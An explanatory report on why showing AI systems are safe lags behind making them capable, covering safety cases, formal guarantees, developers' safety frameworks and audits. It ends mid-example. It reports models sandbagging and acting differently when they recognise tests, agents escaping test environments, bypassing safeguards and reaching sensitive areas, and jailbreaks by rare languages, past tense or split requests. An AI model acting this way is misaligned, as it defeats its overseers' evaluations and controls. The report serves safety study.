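# The gap between what AI systems can do and what can be assured about their safety

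## What assurance means and why it is harder than building capability

The gap between capability and assurance in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between what AI systems can do and what anyone can show about their safety. Developers can make AI systems more capable by training larger models on more data and refining them afterwards, which improves performance on most tasks. Nobody has an equally dependable method for showing that the finished system will behave acceptably once people rely on it. Governments deciding which systems to allow, and hospitals and banks deciding which ones to use, need more evidence than a developer's claims.

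### The basic terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when it tries, and researchers usually measure it by success on tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or passing a law exam. *Assurance* is confidence that a system will operate safely in a stated setting, backed by a justification that others can inspect. A developer's private conviction, even if sound, does not count as assurance because outsiders cannot inspect the reasons for it. Assurance is also specific to its setting, so the same model needs different evidence for tutoring children in algebra than for drafting prescriptions in a hospital.

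A bridge illustrates the difference between capability and assurance. To show that it can carry a lorry, an engineer drives one across it. To show that it will not collapse, she has to account for every load, flood and hard winter of the next century, including combinations that have never happened. The crossing provides a little of the evidence for this, but most comes from her knowledge of how steel behaves, drawings of how the bridge carries its load, a survey of the site, and the fact that the bridge stays essentially the same from one day to the next. For AI systems, most of that evidence is weak or missing.

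*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Assurance depends on what people know about the system, so a system could be perfectly aligned without anyone being able to show it. An *evaluation* is a planned test of a system's capabilities or behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) follows earlier work in separating a system's ability to do something harmful from its tendency to do it. An *agent* is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser. A test showing that an agent can break into a server provides little evidence about when it would try to.

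A *safeguard* is a measure that prevents or limits harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, works on safeguards against misuse. Its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* (March 2025) lists several kinds: training the model to be safe, monitoring its use in real time, giving only vetted users access to more advanced systems, and repairing weaknesses quickly once they are found. Assurance requires showing that an installed safeguard works, for example that the monitoring catches enough of what it should.

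### Why safety is harder to show

Five technical difficulties lie behind the gap, and all of them would remain even if no developer had a commercial reason to hurry.

The simplest reason assurance is harder than building capability is logical. A system has a capability if it succeeds in at least one situation, so a single success proves the claim. A safety claim covers every situation the system will meet, so one bad outcome refutes it, but no number of good outcomes proves it. In practice, engineers ask whether a system is "acceptably safe" in a stated context, which is a weaker claim about how often failures occur. Even so, establishing a very low failure rate by testing alone takes a great many trials, and the claim still covers situations that nobody has tried.

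The same logic applies when developers argue that a model is safe because it cannot do anything dangerous. That is also a claim about every situation, including every way of phrasing a request and every tool a user might attach. A model may fail a test only because the testers asked badly, or even because it held back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. It adds that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points, finds nothing, because bugs often escape such teams, especially when time or access is short.

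The next difficulty comes from how developers build these systems. Nearly all of today's general-purpose systems use deep learning. A developer sets up a large network of simple connected units, feeds it examples, and lets an algorithm adjust the strengths of the connections to improve a score. This method works very well wherever a good score exists. Language models are first scored on how well they predict the next word. For programming, the developer can run the model's code and count the tests it passes. But there is no complete score for safety, because it would have to recognise every unacceptable outcome in every circumstance, and nobody has specified them all.

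Developers therefore train on stand-ins for safety, such as people's ratings of the model's answers or examples of dangerous requests it should refuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend, and that safety training added afterwards may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Users have sometimes got past a model's refusals by asking in a language rare in its training data, and researchers have done so by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In both cases the model had learned something close to the intended rule, and the difference showed only when requests were unlike the training examples.

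Capability scores are incomplete too, since many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure the wrong thing or let models take shortcuts. But programmers soon notice a misleading coding score because the code does not run, whereas a system with a misleading safety score may look exactly like a safe one until it meets a situation in which it behaves unsafely. Safety also becomes harder to assess as capability grows, because people have to judge the behaviour they want to reward. AISI's list of unsolved alignment problems includes how to reward good behaviour correctly when humans can no longer judge it efficiently.

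Assessors also lack a fixed standard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many AI systems replace a human process or an older automated one that nobody ever formally certified. Assessors then have no correct answer to check against, so they try to show that the new system is no worse than what it replaced. This can be a sensible basis for a decision, but it is weaker than showing that a system meets a requirement, and it allows the new system to have the same flaws as the old one.

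A neural network's internal workings come from training, not from the kind of beam-by-beam design that lets engineers explain why a bridge stands. Bengio and colleagues describe models with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which store information in such a spread-out way that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside, but their methods still need large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly.

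This ignorance matters because engineers who understand a mechanism can predict how it will behave in cases they have not tested. An engineer who knows how steel fatigues can judge whether a bridge will last forty years without waiting to see. Classical safety engineering relies heavily on such knowledge. Lee and colleagues describe how engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power start from a precise specification, trace how each component could fail and what would follow, and build a safety argument from the parts upwards. They acknowledge that these arguments do not offer perfect certainty and have long allowed for probability, human operators and gradual drift in how people use a system. But engineers cannot build such an argument for a large neural network, because nobody knows what its parts do. The evidence for its safety is mostly the record of how it behaved when people tried it.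 Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

A record of behaviour in tests would be better evidence of safety if the tests resembled actual use, but general-purpose systems are not built for one fixed setting. The same model will write wedding speeches, search company databases and advise people about chest pain, often through products that other firms build on it. This is a central complaint of *We have no science of safe AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that wants governments to fund safety research. Traditional standards assume a particular use, and CFG proposes basing standards on a model's capabilities instead.

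Even the question of what to test has no simple answer. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the thing to assess is often the complete deployed system, which takes in the model, its memory, its tools, the software that carries out its proposed actions, and the passwords and permissions it holds. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records directly. Give the same agent permission to write, and it can. The model has not changed at all, yet the earlier evidence no longer covers what it might do. The two authors put the general point in the notation of sets. Let K(relevant) be all the behaviours and capabilities that matter in the settings under assessment, and K(assessed) those that evaluation has adequately described. What remains unknown is then

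K(uncharacterised) = K(relevant) \ K(assessed),

where the backslash means "leaving out". The expression cannot serve as an inventory, because nobody knows the full contents of the first set either.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting mismatch an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. In one study they cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, which made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Another study followed models with strong benchmark results through more than 300,000 real medical interactions and still found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Some models can also now distinguish a test from real use and may behave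 differently when they do, so a good test result could reflect behavior that appears only during testing.

Finally, AI systems keep changing. Once engineers have validated an aircraft control system against fixed requirements, the safety argument largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle. AI developers replace and adjust their models far more often, and each change weakens the earlier evidence. How much it weakens is hard to say, because researchers do not understand what a round of training has altered well enough to work out which old test results still apply. The cautious course is therefore to test again. An organisation that depends on a model may not control when it changes. Lee and colleagues note that many applications run on another company's models, which that company can update without notice, so the assessed configuration may no longer be the one in service.

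Sienicki and Sienicki compare the typical time between consequential changes to a deployed system with the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. When the first is shorter, changes can arrive faster than anyone can examine them. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, or the developer may delay deployment until the assessment is done, but it is dangerous to repeatedly release consequential changes before anyone has assessed them.

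### A schematic definition, and what it cannot tell

Sienicki and Sienicki's work is a failure-mode analysis, a study of the ways AI could contribute to catastrophe and of the barriers that might stop it. In it they define a "capability–control gap" as capability minus control at a given time. By control they mean the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. With assurance in place of control, the formula becomes

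G(t) = C(t) − A(t),

where C(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t, A(t) for what people can show about their safe operation, and G(t) for the gap. The substitution changes the meaning somewhat. Control is partly a matter of power: can people stop the system? Assurance is a matter of evidence: can they show that it will operate safely, perhaps because they can stop it? A company might have a shutdown procedure that works perfectly and that it has never tested. It would then have control, and very little assurance.

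If C grows faster than A, then G grows. This follows from the subtraction and doesn't show whether capability is growing faster. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that only measurement could establish that. They give two warnings about the formula, and both apply to the version with assurance.

The direction in which the gap is changing does not show whether there is enough evidence of safety for a particular use. A widening gap may not be dangerous if the safeguards started with a wide margin or the system operates somewhere that limits the harm it could do. For example, if a model used only to sort holiday photographs becomes much better at chemistry, the gap widens with little effect on anyone's safety. A constant gap may already be unsafe, and even a narrowing one can leave a system inadequately protected. If a hospital relies on a system whose errors nobody can bound, the arrangement does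 not become acceptable because the uncertainty has stopped growing.

Capability and assurance also have no common unit. In a hypothetical example, capability rises from 50 to 80 on one index while assurance rises from 20 to 40 on another, so the gap widens from 30 to 40. Doubling the scale of the second index changes no fact about the world, but assurance now rises from 40 to 80 and the gap shrinks from 10 to zero. Rescaling both indices to run from 0 to 1 does not help, because they would still measure unrelated things. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat their equation as "conceptual notation".

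They suggest that a real comparison would need to express capability as the demands it places on a particular safeguard. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour that ought to have a human check, and its staff can properly examine 500. Both numbers count actions that need checking, so the comparison shows a shortfall of 9,500 an hour. It covers only one safeguard, however, and they warn against combining many such comparisons into a single figure, because good protection in one place can hide a weakness in another. The formula is therefore useful for keeping both sides of the problem in view, but not for measuring the gap between them.

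### How official bodies state the problem

Governments and international bodies have described the gap more and more directly. AISI wrote in March 2025 that "the gap between capabilities and mitigations is growing fast". It was concerned about malicious use of AI, the risk of developers losing control of highly intelligent systems, and other destabilising effects on society. It also said that nobody could guarantee that highly capable systems would act as humans intend. Mitigations are measures that reduce harm, which is a narrower idea than assurance. AISI gave no figures for capabilities or mitigations, so its statement is best read as the judgement of a well-placed testing body about its own field.

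The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, addresses assurance more directly, describing an evaluation gap and finding that quantifiable guarantees do not yet exist. Its account of safeguards shows that assurance can improve and still be inadequate. It has become harder to get models to produce harmful outputs, and general-purpose systems are becoming more reliable and secure overall, but users can still sometimes get harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may adopt bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

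In July 2026 a 40-member United Nations scientific panel went further, warning in the announcement of its first report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs this panel, so the two bodies are not wholly independent.

In October, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their most advanced systems, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. This is a reason not to leave assurance until just before release. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models "are advancing faster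 than our ability to manage the risks". It pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. By contrast, an earlier government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, had reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

These bodies variously compare capability with mitigations, scientific understanding, oversight practices, and the ability to manage risk. They do agree, but only loosely, and their agreement does not establish how fast the gap is changing or what anyone should do about it.

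### Five views on what to do

Supporters of safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, think developers should argue for the safety of each system in a stated use and let others examine the argument. Advocates of formal guarantees think evidence from tests will never be enough for the most critical systems, and want mathematical proofs that a machine can check. A third camp expects AI to do much of the safety research, so that assurance can speed up along with capability. Those who want a slowdown doubt that any method will catch up in time, and want developers and governments to hold capability back until one does. Critics of the whole framing say it misdescribes the gap, because safety depends less on the model than on where people use it and what surrounds it there.

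## The view that safety should be argued from evidence, case by case

Nuclear power stations and airliners went into service before engineers understood every way they could fail. Many regulators in such industries came to require the people who build or run a dangerous system to explain why it is safe enough, and to defend that reasoning against others who look for faults in it. This written reasoning is called a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted them.

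Safety engineers who want AI safety argued from evidence, case by case, can accept that models are opaque and tests incomplete. They argue that somebody will decide whether to release each system anyway, and will decide better if the reasons are written down where critics can challenge them. A company that says only that its model passed extensive testing gives critics little to challenge. If it says that criminals cannot misuse the model because a monitor catches 95% of attempts, critics can ask who made the attempts and what happens to the other 5%.

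The method also suits a technology that changes quickly. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety cases are part of goal-setting regulation, in which a regulator sets the level of safety and the developer must show how a particular design reaches it. A duty to argue for safety lasts longer than a rule prescribing specific tests, which may be out of date by the next model. It also gives the work to the people who know the system best.

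### How to build a safety case

Before writing a safety argument, engineers decide what they are judging, which Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes as drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, they leave out risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they cannot control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each possibility is, and set how much risk is acceptable.

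Suppose a company wants to offer a coding agent to small businesses but worries that criminals will use it to break into computers. The *top claim* of its safety case might be that offering the agent to these customers, with the planned safeguards, does not create an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks. Nobody can test that directly, so the company divides it into *sub-claims*. One is that the agent refuses almost all dangerous requests. Another is that a monitoring system stops nearly all the dangerous work the agent fails to refuse. A third is that thieves cannot copy the model and run it without these protections.

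Each sub-claim needs *evidence*, such as the results of red-team attacks, a trial of the monitor, or an inspection of the company's computer security. It also needs an *argument*, which Lee and colleagues define as the rule connecting what people know or assume with the claim they are examining. The argument is easy to leave out because good test results can seem sufficient on their own. Feakins and colleagues find this omission in an early AISI template, where evidence directly supports a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The template doesn't explain why results on the tested attacks should hold for attacks that nobody tried.

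The company must then state its *assumptions*. It may be assuming that real criminals are no more skilled than its red team, or that no customer will receive an unmonitored version. Finally, reviewers look for what safety engineers call *defeaters*, doubts that would break the argument if true. One defeater here is that the model may have held back during testing. The company can answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim (perhaps by offering the agent without internet access), or record it as a risk that whoever approves the release must knowingly accept.

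### Arguments that an AI system is safe

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. An *inability* argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. A *control* argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm, even if the model might otherwise be able to cause it. A *trustworthiness* argument, which others call an alignment argument, is that the model would not attempt the harm even if it had the opportunity. A *deference* argument, intended for much more powerful systems, would rest on the judgement of AI advisers already shown to be credible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve developers' safety policies, that safety cases for advanced AI typically use the first three.

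An argument from inability is the easiest of these to support, since it needs only a thorough test of what the model can do. It is also the first to stop working as models become more capable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's model Astra had neared the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. A developer in that position has to argue from control instead, by showing that its safeguards work against determined opponents, possibly including the model itself. Trustworthiness is harder still to support, because the evidence must show how the model would behave if it could cause harm and expected nobody to stop it.

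Researchers soon turned these broad kinds of argument into more detailed guides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) advised governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues later criticised this AISI template. AISI researchers also sketched a safety case based on control.

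In January 2026, Lee and colleagues went further and classified the parts of such cases. They distinguish five types of argument. A demonstrative argument shows that a claim holds, a comparative one sets the system against an alternative, and a causal one explains why the system behaves as it does. Risk-based arguments concern how likely and how bad a harm would be, and normative ones rest on rules or values. Their seven families of evidence range from tests and expert judgement to records of real use and formal proofs. They then combine these parts into patterns for four recurring problems: capabilities that developers discover only after training a model, systems with no correct answer to compare against, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

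They apply the approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. Nobody has a definitive ranking of the bids, so it makes sense to compare the system with the process it would replace. With a standard pattern, reviewers know what such a comparison should contain and can spot omissions more easily. But the pattern cannot supply missing evidence, and a company could fill in every part of it with weak material.

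Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint, which is that most of AI researchers' safety cases concern the moment of release and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems in the finished model and did not find enough to stop the release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. On this view, a safety case should begin with the earliest decisions about training and continue until the developer retires the system. If AI developers leave out that practice, the success of safety cases in other industries gives little reason to trust theirs.

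### Two safeguards and the assumption of independence

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, covers filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access restrictions, and tests before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar "defense in depth" from research to public release. An attack then has to get past every layer, but a layer adds less protection if it tends to fail when the others do.

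Suppose the coding agent fails to refuse 1% of dangerous attempts, and the monitor misses 5% of what gets through. If the two safeguards fail independently, the share of attempts that succeeds is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

Out of 100,000 attempts, 1,000 get past the agent's refusals, and 50 of those also get past the monitor.

Now suppose that in one out of every ten cases where the refusal fails, whatever defeated it also disables the monitor. In the other nine the monitor still misses 5%. The share that succeeds becomes

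0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.00145, or 0.145%.

That is 145 successful attempts instead of 50, even though the agent refuses just as often and the monitor works as well as before in nine cases out of ten.

Shared failures like this can have ordinary causes. The monitor may itself be a language model that was trained on much the same text as the agent, so a request in a rare language could confuse both. Attackers also talk to each other, so once one finds a trick that defeats both safeguards, others will copy it, and the one-in-ten figure from earlier tests will be too low.

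Wrongly assuming independence can also lead engineers to work on the wrong thing. If they improve the monitor until it misses only 1%, the number of successes calculated under independence falls from 50 to 10. With the shared weakness, the number falls only from 145 to 109, because 100 of the successes do not depend on how good the monitor is.

Testing each safeguard separately may not reveal this. On a general sample of dangerous requests, the monitor would miss about 5%. Testers have to run it on the attempts that have already got past the refusals, where it would miss 14.5%. A sound safety case would therefore treat independence as a claim that needs its own evidence. The second safeguard is still well worth having, because it cuts the share of dangerous requests that get through from 1% to 0.145%, but a company that reported 0.05% would overstate its protection nearly threefold.

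### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying safety cases before a model is finished. It calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced models continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automatic score rewards its successes. The proposal partly answers the complaint that safety cases for AI start too late. It also fits the concern AISI raised two weeks later about risks that emerge during development.

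OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes the guidelines, which call for documentation of alignment training, containment and monitoring. In training, OpenAI wants staff and AI agents to find and fix flawed tasks that let a model earn a high score by cheating, and to track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. For containment, red teams should keep attacking the closed environments in which models run, and the company should keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training should pause automatically.

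The guidelines also call for a "dissent report" once a safety case is complete. Another employee looks for flaws in the case and writes the report, which includes a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument, and the company should have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

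*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. It also says that OpenAI had announced earlier that day that it was pausing the training of its latest model, after reports of agents behaving unexpectedly and gaining access to sensitive areas.

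A veto is a stronger check than a majority vote, because one worried executive can stop a run. However, everyone who holds a veto works for the company, and a research leader may have to judge a run that their own department wants. OpenAI proposes to use performance reviews to hold a run's leaders accountable for its safety case, which might help if the same reviews do not reward speed more. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are better evidence of what it thinks a developer should do than of what it does.

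### What developers have committed to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how companies manage AI risks, studied the *frontier safety frameworks* of twelve developers. These frameworks are published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The team scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant that the framework did not mention the matter, and 100% meant exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

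The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve a great deal just by adopting one another's practices.

The lowest scores within risk treatment were for what Stelling and colleagues call "assurance processes". They use the term more narrowly than this report does. They mean ways to provide positive evidence of safety when security and misuse safeguards are not enough, chiefly against loss of control over a model. Several of their criteria closely match parts of a safety case.

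| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance processes overall | 30% (OpenAI) | Median 6%; nine of twelve at 10% or below |
| Evidence that these processes meet their targets | 50% (OpenAI) | All eleven others at 10% or below |
| The assumptions on which they depend | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Ten of twelve at 10% or below |
| Measurable targets for misuse safeguards | 10% | None higher |
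| Proof that misuse safeguards meet their targets | 25% (six developers) | None higher |

The row on measurable targets shows that no framework in the study set a figure such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past a model's refusals. Without such figures, outsiders reading these documents could not multiply the failure rates of the two safeguards in the example, let alone assess whether the failures were independent.

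The study has limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little could score lower than a careless one that promises a lot. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not assess its quality. Their benchmark was deliberately ambitious and drew on a scheme that their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to develop. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. The scores also reflect the companies' documents at one point in time. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and by August it was rewriting the framework that the study had scored. The findings on missing figures and unstated assumptions are more dependable than the exact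 ranking, because they hold across nearly all twelve companies and do not depend on small differences in score.

### Graded independent audits

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, and its value depends on how much the auditor can see. An auditor who reads only the finished safety case can tell whether its reasoning is coherent. One with access to the model can repeat the tests and try new ones. The auditor needs internal records and conversations with staff to find out whether the company left out unfavourable results. One-off audits also go out of date when the system changes, so the most thorough audits keep auditors inside the company to follow decisions as they happen.

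Some proposals would match the strictness of oversight to the danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for the United States, would have government agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. Its models are the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, much as federal supervisors do at large banks. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

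Under such a scheme, a company could not choose both its own definition of danger and the test for it. The levels would be hard to set. Biosafety levels work because specialists know much about how each germ spreads, whereas a model's hazard can change when a customer gives it a new tool. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the safety case under continuous review. Developers would update it as new test results came in, a government body or accredited third party would check it, and a shared registry would store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could trace changes.

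AI companies have begun to give outsiders more access, though less than some had promised. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November for a first phase. Mowshowitz thinks well of the assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than employee-level access.

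Independence also requires that the company cannot interfere with auditors' findings. Every framework that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 0% on committing to this. Several jurisdictions now have laws that refer to developers' frameworks, but a legal duty to publish a framework does not by itself give an auditor access to the evidence behind it.

### When a case is persuasive and wrong

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so they may choose evidence that supports that conclusion and then stop looking. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that satisfies the rules without making anyone safer. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft's safety case, completed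 shortly before the accident, had missed serious dangers. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, had undermined the work.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects the same to happen with AI. Under the proposals he discusses, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it fails to do so. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He therefore expects the cases to rest on "unprincipled judgements", made by reviewers under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

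Supporters of safety cases have three replies. One is to state explicitly how confident reviewers are in the argument, because a low estimate of risk means little if the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a serious failure at 1 in 10,000 a year. Reviewers are 90% confident in the argument, and think the chance could be 1 in 100 if it is mistaken. Their overall estimate is then

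0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about 1 in 900. More than nine tenths of this risk comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. More tests of the kind already in the case would hardly help, so the developer would do better to look for a separate line of evidence that does not share its assumptions. The weakness of this reply is that the 90% is itself a judgement, and reviewers under pressure can inflate it.

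Independent challenge addresses that pressure more directly. A dissent report gives someone the job of finding flaws, and an outside auditor has less to lose from a delay. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do the job properly. Challengers need time, access, and enough power for their objections to affect the decision. In principle, the method clearly rules out deploying a dangerous model if no convincing case exists for it, but someone has to be willing to refuse. Westover and the method's supporters disagree largely about whether companies and auditors would do so when billions of dollars depended on it.

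The remaining reply is that a safety case should change as people learn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company then paused access and built new tests from those failures. A living safety case is supposed to work this way, and many other industries became safer by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn in this way. Starting with a small group of users limits the harm from early mistakes, but it offers little protection against a failure that appears only once the system is in wide use.

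## The view that critical systems need mathematical guarantees

A safety case may rest on any kind of evidence, including expert judgement, and succeeds if reviewers find it convincing. Some computer scientists consider this standard too weak for systems whose failure would be intolerable, such as software that controls a power grid or a future AI more intelligent than its overseers. They want a mathematical guarantee, which a machine can check, that such systems will stay within stated limits.

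*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this view in full. Its 17 authors include Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper argues that AI systems at least as dangerous as aircraft, nuclear power stations or medical devices should face standards at least as strict. It also argues that, above some level of risk, developers should have to justify high confidence that a system is safe, which they cannot do with tests alone.

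One of their examples is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is extremely hard to find without knowing what to look for. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than about once in a million miles, but only while conditions on the road stay the same. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

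The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the later failure rate is below 0.4% a decade. Dalrymple and his co-authors credit the improvement to a deeper theory of civil engineering, though better materials and inspection presumably helped too.

### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and produces a guarantee that others can inspect.

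For an insulin pump with an AI controller, the world model would consist of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with ranges for unpredictable factors such as mealtimes. The specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any year stays below one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the controller meets this specification for every pattern of meals within the ranges. Without a world model, the verifier could establish only facts about the pump's output, such as that it never exceeds a certain dose. This wouldn't ensure safety, because a dose that is safe after dinner may be dangerous in the middle of the night.

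The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. Where that is out of reach, the authors would accept an upper limit on the probability of harm,

P(violation, according to the world model) ≤ δ,

where δ is a level of risk that society has chosen, ideally through public deliberation. They would also accept an estimate of this limit that is certain to approach the right answer as the computer does more work, though that is a weaker assurance.

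The words "according to the world model" matter a great deal, because the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including that possibility in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1 in 10,000, that comes to about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. This is one reason to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again. No proof can supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from observation, which brings back some of the uncertainty the proof was meant to remove.

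The paper grades possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The options for a world model range from having none, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models mathematically proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers are graded from level 0 to level 10, and the paper calls for at least level 8 for strong guarantees, which excludes even very thorough automated testing. Without such a scale, a company could call any simulator a world model and any test a verifier.

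A *gatekeeper* uses the three parts to keep the AI from acting on the world directly. Suppose an AI plans the next hour's flows on an electricity network. It submits the plan with a proof that the plan keeps every line within its limits. A checker examines the proof, and the plan reaches the equipment only if the proof is valid. Otherwise a simpler backup controller takes over. Monitors also check for signs that the real network no longer matches the model. The backup is essential because many critical systems, such as the controller of a moving car, are not safe to switch off.

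This arrangement works even if nobody understands the neural network, because the checker needs only its output. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is routine, and a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of readable code. The authors also expect a domain to be easier to describe than an expert's skill in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody could write down everything a grandmaster knows.

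### A certificate, worked through

A *certificate* is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the safety property. Suppose a controller keeps a machine close to a target temperature, and let x be the error in degrees. At each step the controller removes a tenth of the error, while draughts and other disturbances add an amount w:

x(next) = 0.9x + w.

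The world model includes the assumption that |w| never exceeds 0.5. The machine breaks if the error exceeds 10 degrees in either direction, so the specification is that |x| never exceeds 10.

The certificate here is the range from −5 to 5. If the error is within that range now, then at the next step it can be at most

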